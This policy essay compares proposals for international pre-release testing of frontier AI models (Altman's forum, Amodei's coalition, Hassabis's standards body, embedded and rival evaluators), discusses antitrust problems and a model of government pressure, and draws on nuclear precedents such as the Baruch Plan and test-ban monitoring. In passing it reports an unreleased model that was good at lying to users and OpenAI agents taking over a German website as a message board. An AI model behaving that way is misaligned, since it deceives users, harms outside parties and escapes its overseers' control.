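The American government wants companies to sell AI abroad, but it also wants to be able to stop them. Cutting off foreign customers can lower the value of American AI firms, as Macron warned at Evian. The companies bear most of that loss, while the government gains the power to block sales. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump also opposed the slowdown that Amodei later proposed, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, a month of testing is worthwhile only if it prevents something worse than a month's delay.

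Allied governments want immediate access to new AI models, but they also want time to test them before release. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in June that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". In September von der Leyen said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could help them slow down, and promised to work with Canada and Britain on testing, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A government that demands a model immediately can hardly ask the company to delay it for tests unless government testers get the model early. Allies therefore value pre-deployment access more than the leading companies do.

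### Altman's forum and Amodei's coalition

At Evian on 17 June, Sam Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. He said companies should not be left to handle AI safety alone, Newsday (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued in a report two weeks earlier that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

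Altman's reported remarks leave open whether the forum would test models itself or discuss what others had found. It could set standards without seeing any unreleased model, as the International Network has done. But to give an impartial analysis of a new model's abilities before release, it would need access to that model or to a national institute's results. A forum that fully matched his description would be closer to a joint facility than one that only set standards.

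Amodei came to the same lunch a week after publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for qualified third parties to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI research done by AI, which could make the other dangers grow faster. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

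Amodei would extend this to other countries through a coalition of democracies with compatible standards, whose regulators would learn from each other. Members would share chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so there would be no common body. Because the members' rules would be similar, a company could use much the same evidence in several countries, which Amodei openly says would reduce the burden on industry.

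The coalition could work without a joint facility if its members accepted each other's test results. But only a few governments have testers as good as Britain's, and smaller members would have to rely on other members' testers. A shared facility would be the obvious way to give them a part in the testing.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan for a new institution. Under the plan, the United States would set up and oversee the body, although the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) calls it an international watchdog. Hassabis hoped it would be a starting point for international standards.

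His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the AI body would work as follows:

1. The industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford good researchers and enough computing power. Independent technical experts and people from the open-source community would sit on its board.
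2. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that affect national security. It would update its tests every three months at first, and eventually write secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could sell them in the United States. This would apply to foreign and open models too, while models from start-ups and universities that were not at the frontier would remain exempt.
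5. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Industry funding would solve the money problem that has held back CAISI, but it would also make the industry the main source of income for the people who judge its products. An independent board helps limit this conflict of interest, but a fixed levy that companies cannot reduce after a bad result would probably help more.

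ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body, since the only reason Hassabis gives is access to the American market. That access would be enough for Mistral or Cohere if they wanted American customers, but it would mean little to a Chinese laboratory that gives its models away. China had also already called for a global organisation open to all countries.

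The plan would make allied governments less likely to get a joint facility, because the laboratories would have one well-funded tester close to home and could say that a second test added nothing. Britain and France would learn only what the American body chose to tell them, unless they got seats on its board or could send staff. Amending the plan to allow this would be cheaper than building a rival institution, but the United States would have to agree.

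### Embedded evaluators and tests by rivals

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He named METR, an American non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, as a possible evaluator.

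Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Embedded evaluators would test the finished model and see how the company trains it and whether the company follows its own rules. Even the British testers reportedly cannot see the training. Embedded evaluators might have noticed problems in OpenAI's tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

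For allies, it matters most who reads the evaluators' reports. If the reports go only to the company and the American government, France learns nothing new. A British evaluator could work inside Anthropic, but the June export controls covered even the company's own foreign employees, so a similar order would immediately shut that evaluator out.

Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. They would be good at it, because few people know better than OpenAI's researchers how a model like Claude might fail. But a rival would see the product early and might exaggerate its faults to delay the launch. Laboratories that test each other regularly might also become lenient, since each will soon want leniency from the other.

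OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun negotiating a narrower version of this idea. According to Fladgate, they want a legally binding agreement under which each could test the other's commercially available models through the ordinary programming interface, without keeping the other's data. This would protect trade secrets quite well. Because the models would already be on sale, however, the tests would find flaws for the companies to repair but give no warning before release.

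The proposals would affect a joint facility in different ways:

| Proposal | Who would test | Effect on a joint facility |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Not settled | Needs one, or national results, to analyse unreleased models |
| Amodei's coalition | Agencies or licensed testers in each country | Could work without one if members accept each other's results |
| Hassabis's standards body | An American body with federal agencies | Would replace one, unless allies can join |
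| Embedded evaluators | Independent groups inside each company | Could supply one with information, or give companies a reason to refuse it |
| Musk's mutual tests | Rival companies | Would replace part of its work, without informing governments |

### Do companies need any of this?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace and need no coordinated intervention. The best evidence for this came later in September, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had shown that the model was good at lying to users. No regulator is known to have told OpenAI to withhold the model.

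This incentive works well when a fault would annoy customers, but it is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders or the company can keep it quiet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board, and that company officials had kept the incident to themselves while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Concern for public trust can also give a company a reason to hide an accident. The German government could not rely on OpenAI's concern for its reputation to find out what had happened on a German site.

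Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises a different objection. Quoted by Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. That is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But the objection is serious after the dispute over Fable 5, in which a letter from one minister took two models offline. A joint facility would reduce the risk of such shutdowns if several governments had to agree on a finding, but it would do little if Washington alone still decided how to act on that finding.

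### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making certain agreements on prices or output. If three laboratories agreed not to release a new model before March, they would be limiting supply, whatever their motive. Courts condemn some agreements of this kind automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

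Amodei therefore asked for government help with the second step of his plan. He wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce antitrust law. A few days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

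Ferguson had another reason to be wary. In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreed slowdown would remove what he regarded as a sign of a healthy market.

It is unclear how much the companies are asking for. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

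Lehane and Amodei may be thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably warn each other about a jailbreak without much legal risk, and several experts noted that American authorities already allow competitors to share information on cybersecurity. An agreement on when to train or release models is legally far riskier. A legal analysis in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would need no new law, but it might not cover a joint pause.

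Gomez objected to the waiver on behalf of companies outside the leading group. He wrote that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". This was consistent with the consensus he had reported at Evian that "we need something", because the governments were present there.

A joint facility run by governments would avoid much of this dispute, because each company would deal with the facility separately and would not have to tell its rivals anything. If the law required 30 days of testing there for every frontier model, the companies would all wait without having agreed among themselves to do so. Anyone who opposes a cartel of laboratories therefore has a fairly good reason to want public testers. However, the facility could not set the pace of research this way unless governments also gave it power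 over training.

### Why a request can be enough

The White House's September request to keep new models from British testers had no legal force. But Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying Politico, said it made the companies choose between refusing the British institute and displeasing the White House. A simple numerical model, with purely illustrative numbers, shows why they might comply.

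Suppose that sharing a new model early with an ally is worth *B* to the company. The British testers find flaws free of charge, for example, and their government is grateful. Suppose also that sharing raises the chance of retaliation at home by *p*, and that retaliation would cost the company *L*. It shares only if

*B* > *p* × *L*.

If the benefit is 2 and the loss is 100, the expected loss equals the benefit when *p* is 2%. A company that sees a 3% chance of retaliation expects to lose 3 to gain 2, so it keeps the model at home even though it thinks retaliation is very unlikely.

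The White House can put pressure on a company without threatening or even intending retaliation, as long as the company cannot rule it out. After June, retaliation was easy to imagine because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Outsiders can hardly see when such pressure succeeds, because a company that complies never suffers the retaliation.

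The request was also only for a delay. If Anthropic can still show the British a model three weeks later, it loses only part of the benefit. If that part is worth 1, a chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to make it wait.

Several changes would alter the result:

| Change | Value of sharing early | Chance of retaliation above which the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2% |
| The ally can punish a refusal, at an expected cost of 10 | 12 | 12% |
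| Allied contracts worth 20 depend on early tests | 22 | 22% |
| The home government gives explicit permission | 2 | 2%, but the actual chance falls close to zero |

A legal duty to share also makes refusal expensive, but how expensive depends on enforcement. A fine of 50 that the company expects to pay one time in five has an expected cost of only 10. The duty may also lower the chance of retaliation, because the company can tell Washington that it had no choice. According to Fladgate, the withholding of Mythos 5.1 increased the pressure in Britain to give UK AISI a basis in law. But a company could avoid such a duty by keeping the model off the market, as it could with the EU's AI Act.

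Market access works the same way, provided the contracts depend on early testing. If Washington stops the sale, the company loses the 20 whatever it does.

A joint facility could give a company more reason to agree to testing by combining what several governments offer. If ten governments each offered something worth 2 in return for one early test, the total would be 20. If retaliation would mean a loss of 100, the company would refuse only if it put the chance of retaliation above 20%. But ten governments are more likely to leak than one, and a test for them would be harder to keep quiet, so Washington might react more strongly than it would to a test by Britain alone.

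Explicit permission from the home government is the most effective change, because it brings the chance of retaliation close to zero. Even a benefit of 2 is then enough, so allies don't have to offer more. If the reversal reported in October is real, it should have this effect for Britain, but permission that officials can withdraw by telephone leaves some of the risk. Written permission to share every new model with UK AISI for, say, two years would be much more useful to a company planning its tests.

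The model leaves out a good deal. A company that cares about safety for its own sake will value the British tests more. It may also agree with the White House that Americans should go first. Anthropic's compliance therefore proves only that a fairly small fear would have been enough to produce it, not that the company was afraid.

### Sincere, strategic or both

Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares when their leaders called for a slower pace, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A company can publicly support safety without giving up much, and doing so may reassure investors. Such support is therefore weaker evidence of what the company believes than the sacrifices it makes while its rivals carry on.

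Anthropic has given up the most. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's behaviour, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

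Outsiders cannot tell whether the training would have started in November, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. The company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This difference is compatible with a sincere belief in the longer wait, because the danger depends on what other companies do, and a company that waits 90 days alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

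*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of Anthropic's actions that point the other way, compiled by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a new version of the company's safety policy that drops its unilateral promises to slow down, and a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin says the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Such a bill does not fit well with Amodei's November principles, under which federal law would be a minimum and states could be stricter in many areas.

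Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting export controls. He conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. His own theory of how Anthropic influences the industry depends on mixed motives, since a sincere safety practice can also help a company hire people. In the November essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, so that those companies would adopt the same practices.

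The request for antitrust guidance also predates the stock market plans and the summer's accidents, at least in public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. This is evidence against the theory that Amodei invented the problem in September to impress investors, though Anthropic may have wanted the guidance all along because it would benefit from it.

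There is less evidence about the other laboratories. OpenAI shelved a planned product, GPT-6.1 Astra, and is negotiating a binding agreement with Anthropic, but it also kept the German incident quiet. Hassabis offered the most detailed plan and discussed it with nearly every major laboratory, yet Google did not sign the Paris Call and kept up a fast pace of releases. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, and xAI did not sign the Paris Call either.

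On the whole, the leading companies seem to support testing sincerely, Anthropic most clearly, but their preferences about who does it are largely strategic. They would be most comfortable with an American body, evaluators they have invited, or rivals bound by a contract. Each option lets them prove that someone has checked their models without giving a foreign government rights over them. A company that wanted to show support for joint testing could publicly ask Washington for standing permission to share its models with allied institutes. It could also write a fixed starting date for the institutes' tests into its agreements.

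## Nuclear precedents with known outcomes

The United States was the dominant partner in nuclear technology long before it became one in AI. In 1946 it stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain, and it did not resume until 1958. Also in 1946, it offered to put atomic energy under international ownership, on terms the Soviet Union refused. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the treaty's monitoring system went into operation anyway.

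### Britain's exclusion and return

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt combined their countries' efforts under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, and a year later they agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park to keep working together after the war. Both agreements were secret, even from Congress. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park text.

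In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to give classified atomic information to any foreign state, including Britain. Most members who voted for it did not know that a president had promised to share such information with the British.

Britain then built its own bomb and exploded it off the Australian coast in October 1952. The UK Defence Journal quotes a British nuclear engineer, Leonard Owen, who thought the act was "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made the British think for themselves. But the bomb did not persuade the Americans to resume cooperation. A month later they tested a hydrogen bomb, which made the British design look outdated. Congress relaxed the act in 1954 but still kept weapon designs from allies.

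The reversal began in October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to a Wikipedia summary quoted by Lowry (2018), President Dwight Eisenhower declared the two countries "interdependent" and promised to ask Congress to amend the act. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, feared that a special relationship with Britain would complicate relations with other allies. Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, expected the responsible committee in Congress to refuse to share hydrogen bomb secrets. He advised drafting the amendments vaguely enough to give the president the authority he needed without provoking the committee.

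Eisenhower won over the committee's chairman, Carl Durham, and Congress changed the law. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The agreement and its 1959 amendments covered exchanges of warheads and materials, as the historian Stoddart explains in *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision*. A separate agreement in 1963 helped Britain to buy Polaris missiles.

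### British capability or Sputnik

Historians disagree about what changed American minds. Some mainly credit Britain's progress with the hydrogen bomb, while others think the shock of Sputnik mattered more, because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to an American city.

The dates suggest that Sputnik was the trigger. Britain's first hydrogen bomb tests, in May and June 1957, produced much less power than planned, and the first fully successful one took place on 8 November. Eisenhower had made his promise two weeks earlier, though the Americans may already have expected the British to succeed soon. Having an atomic bomb for five years had also not got Britain the exchange it wanted.

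On the other hand, the amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and in 1958 Britain was the only one. Later events also support the view that American cooperation depended on Britain's capability. British officials recalled in a 1980s memo that between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had largely stopped testing weapons, the Americans "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters", according to Nonpro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024). The Soviet threat persisted throughout those years, so it cannot explain the change. But the officials may have had an interest in saying this, since people who want money for weapons research have good reason to warn that an ally will lose interest without it.

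Sputnik probably explains when the Americans changed the law, and British capability explains why Britain benefited. Neither was enough without political trust. France faced the same Soviet threat and exploded its first bomb in 1960, but got no comparable agreement at the time. In December 1962 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told the Americans that he understood their worry about other allies. He compared the British–American relationship to "a kind of founder company", according to the official record from the National Security Archive (1962).

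The United States therefore shared only when it felt threatened and had a trusted partner with something to offer in return. Even then, the two countries exchanged designs and materials between separate national programmes and did not create a common laboratory. This was closer to sharing results than to running a joint facility.

The agreement also left Britain dependent on the United States. Britain needed Polaris because the United States had cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile it had planned to supply. In the 1980s, British officials still worried that Washington might end the cooperation. Nonpro Archive argues that the cooperation now depends more on politics than on British skill, and cites the move to extend the agreement indefinitely as a sign of this.

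### What the Baruch Plan would have created

In early 1946 an American government committee asked a small group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of its thinking. The group proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly on the dangerous parts of atomic energy work, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The authority would own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons, and its scientists would develop peaceful uses of atomic energy. Only the authority would have been allowed to do research on atomic explosives, according to an American summary published by ICAAD.

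The consultants preferred ownership by the authority because it would make inspection easier. If states may own plants that produce bomb material, an inspector has to prove that a plant's owner is secretly diverting some of the output. Finding such a plant in national hands proves a violation if only the authority may own one. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden plants, but they would not have to audit hundreds of legal ones.

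President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to block it. He announced his version on 14 June 1946.

### The order of steps and the veto

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different proposal, which reversed the order:

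| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority takes control of atomic energy, in stages | States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of ratification |
| Later | The United States gives up its bombs as control advances | States agree on ways to check compliance |
| Punishing a violator | By majority vote, without a veto | In the Security Council, with the veto |

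Each order was dangerous for the side that had to move first. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American troops were leaving Europe quickly, and Washington relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet forces there. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the Soviet argument that negotiations could not be fair as long as the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce others.

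The veto caused a similar problem. The Soviet Union could use it to block its own punishment for breaking the rules, but giving it up would have meant facing majority votes in a body where most members sided with the United States. Soviet diplomats later complained that the authority would have been an international trust under American control. The veto may have mattered less than both sides thought, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war under any voting rules.

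The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote had no practical effect.

### Could a better negotiator have succeeded?

The main disagreement about the plan is whether American rigidity killed it or Stalin would have refused any plan. Some people were already blaming Baruch during the negotiations. Time, which considered the plan sound, complained that he treated the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage. The American government also kept producing uranium, plutonium and new weapons during the talks, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the plants involved. This made it harder to believe that the United States would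 give up its weapons.

Soviet documents also show some movement in Moscow's position. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", though within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these documents but does not treat them as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. He had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

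Gromyko's memory is weak evidence after so long, but the crash programme is strong evidence, because Stalin was spending scarce resources on it soon after a ruinous war. A more flexible negotiator might have kept the talks alive longer, but probably could not have produced an authority that owned Soviet atomic plants. The joint facility was never created because no order of steps would have kept both sides safe during the transition. The Soviet Union could also get the bomb without anyone's permission, so it lost little by refusing the plan.

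### How the test-ban monitoring system works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system is a joint facility in the full sense, with its own staff, budget and data. The system uses four kinds of station, and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how many were in service at the end of 2025:

| Type | What it detects or does | Planned | Certified |
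|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary and auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound waves in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Analyse radioactive samples | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

After an underground explosion, the seismic stations record the shock wave at different times. The wave travels at roughly 8 km per second through the rock below the Earth's crust, so if one station records it 50 seconds before another, the source is about 400 km closer to the first. With each additional station, fewer places fit all the arrival times, until only a small area remains.

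Analysts then look at the shape of the waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake usually happens when blocks of rock slip past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. But analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a large conventional one using seismic data alone. The radionuclide stations can help by detecting radioactive gases, such as xenon, that sometimes leak out of the ground. Scientists use weather data to calculate where the gas came from. This is difficult because the air always contains some radioactive xenon from other sources, and the amount varies a lot.

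The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna almost immediately. Its analysts produce bulletins of what happened and where, and every signatory gets the bulletins and the raw data. The organisation leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. With this data, a small country can check an accusation without relying on American or Russian intelligence.

### Its record

The system detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. It can identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a 6 February statement by the CTBTO (2026).

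That statement was a response to an American accusation, made in February 2026, that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020. An American official put the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The monitoring system had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. In a second statement, on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that both were far below 500 tonnes and that its data alone could not show what had caused them.

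Inspectors might have found out more on the ground, but they cannot go yet. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), a state may request an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force, and the organisation's executive council must then approve it. For now the inspectors can only practise, as about 250 experts did in Namibia in October and November 2026, when they spent six weeks looking for signs of a simulated nuclear test.

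### Operating without the treaty

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of these ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

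Work on the monitoring system could start before the treaty was in force because the treaty requires the system to be ready on the day it takes effect. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build it. The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but President Bill Clinton promised to continue the American moratorium on tests. The CTBTO's *Statement on the United States Senate vote* said that its staff would go on building the system. The United States remained a signatory and therefore a member of the commission.

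The United States also kept paying, though not always on time. The commission suspended American voting rights on 1 January 2008 over unpaid dues and restored them after the country paid $23.8 million in February, according to the Congressional Research Service. For 2013, the government asked Congress for $33 million plus a special contribution of $3.5 million, according to the service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013).

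The United States had good reasons to stay in the system. It provides evidence about other countries' tests that third parties are more likely to believe than an American accusation. It does not require foreigners to enter American weapons laboratories, and there are no American tests for the stations to detect while the United States keeps its moratorium. China and Russia presumably made a similar calculation, since both host stations and China had another one certified in 2025.

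This joint facility was possible because governments could separate measurement from the legal ban and from punishment. They could agree to collect data while disagreeing about the treaty.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement on the legal status of their stations, and customs officials can hold up spare parts. The 2026 budget is about $139 million, unchanged from 2025 despite inflation. By the end of 2025, members had paid about 84% of that year's dues, compared with roughly 95% of the dollar portion a year earlier. In August 2026 the EU urged countries to pay what they owed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, which the system cannot stop, though it would record larger tests.

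### Where the comparison with AI fails

Eisenhower could offer Britain weapon designs in 1958 because the American government owned them. Private companies own the leading AI models, so an American president who wanted to share them with an ally would have to persuade or force the companies to hand them over. But a company can make its own agreement with a foreign government. UK AISI received new models this way for years, without a legal change like the amendment to the McMahon Act. An international authority that owned the dangerous facilities, as the Baruch Plan proposed, would now have to buy out shareholders as well as satisfy governments.

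Software is also much easier to copy. A country that receives a bomb design still needs factories and uranium or plutonium to build the bomb, whereas a country that receives a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since. Still, nobody could verify a promise to destroy all copies of a model the way inspectors can watch workers dismantle a bomb.

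AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Britain waited twelve years for the Mutual Defence Agreement, and the nuclear knowledge shared under it was still valuable. An ally that waited twelve years for access to AI models would have missed many generations of them. A joint AI testing facility would have to keep replacing its tests, whereas the test-ban stations have monitored for the same physical signals since the 1990s, so governments can spread the stations' cost over decades.

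For monitoring, the most important difference is that nothing in AI is as easy to detect as a nuclear explosion. A nuclear test shakes the ground on other continents, and the country responsible cannot prevent it. From outside, a large training run can look much like ordinary work for customers, and as Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. Outside evidence about AI would often be as ambiguous as the two faint tremors of 2020, which nobody could explain without visiting the site.

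AI chips depend on fewer manufacturers than nuclear goods do, which makes AI easier to control in this respect. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear exporters restrict, but only one to three companies at many steps in the production of AI chips. This is a large part of why he and others borrow from the nuclear agencies. He adds that the comparison would be weaker if training became more efficient or more scattered.
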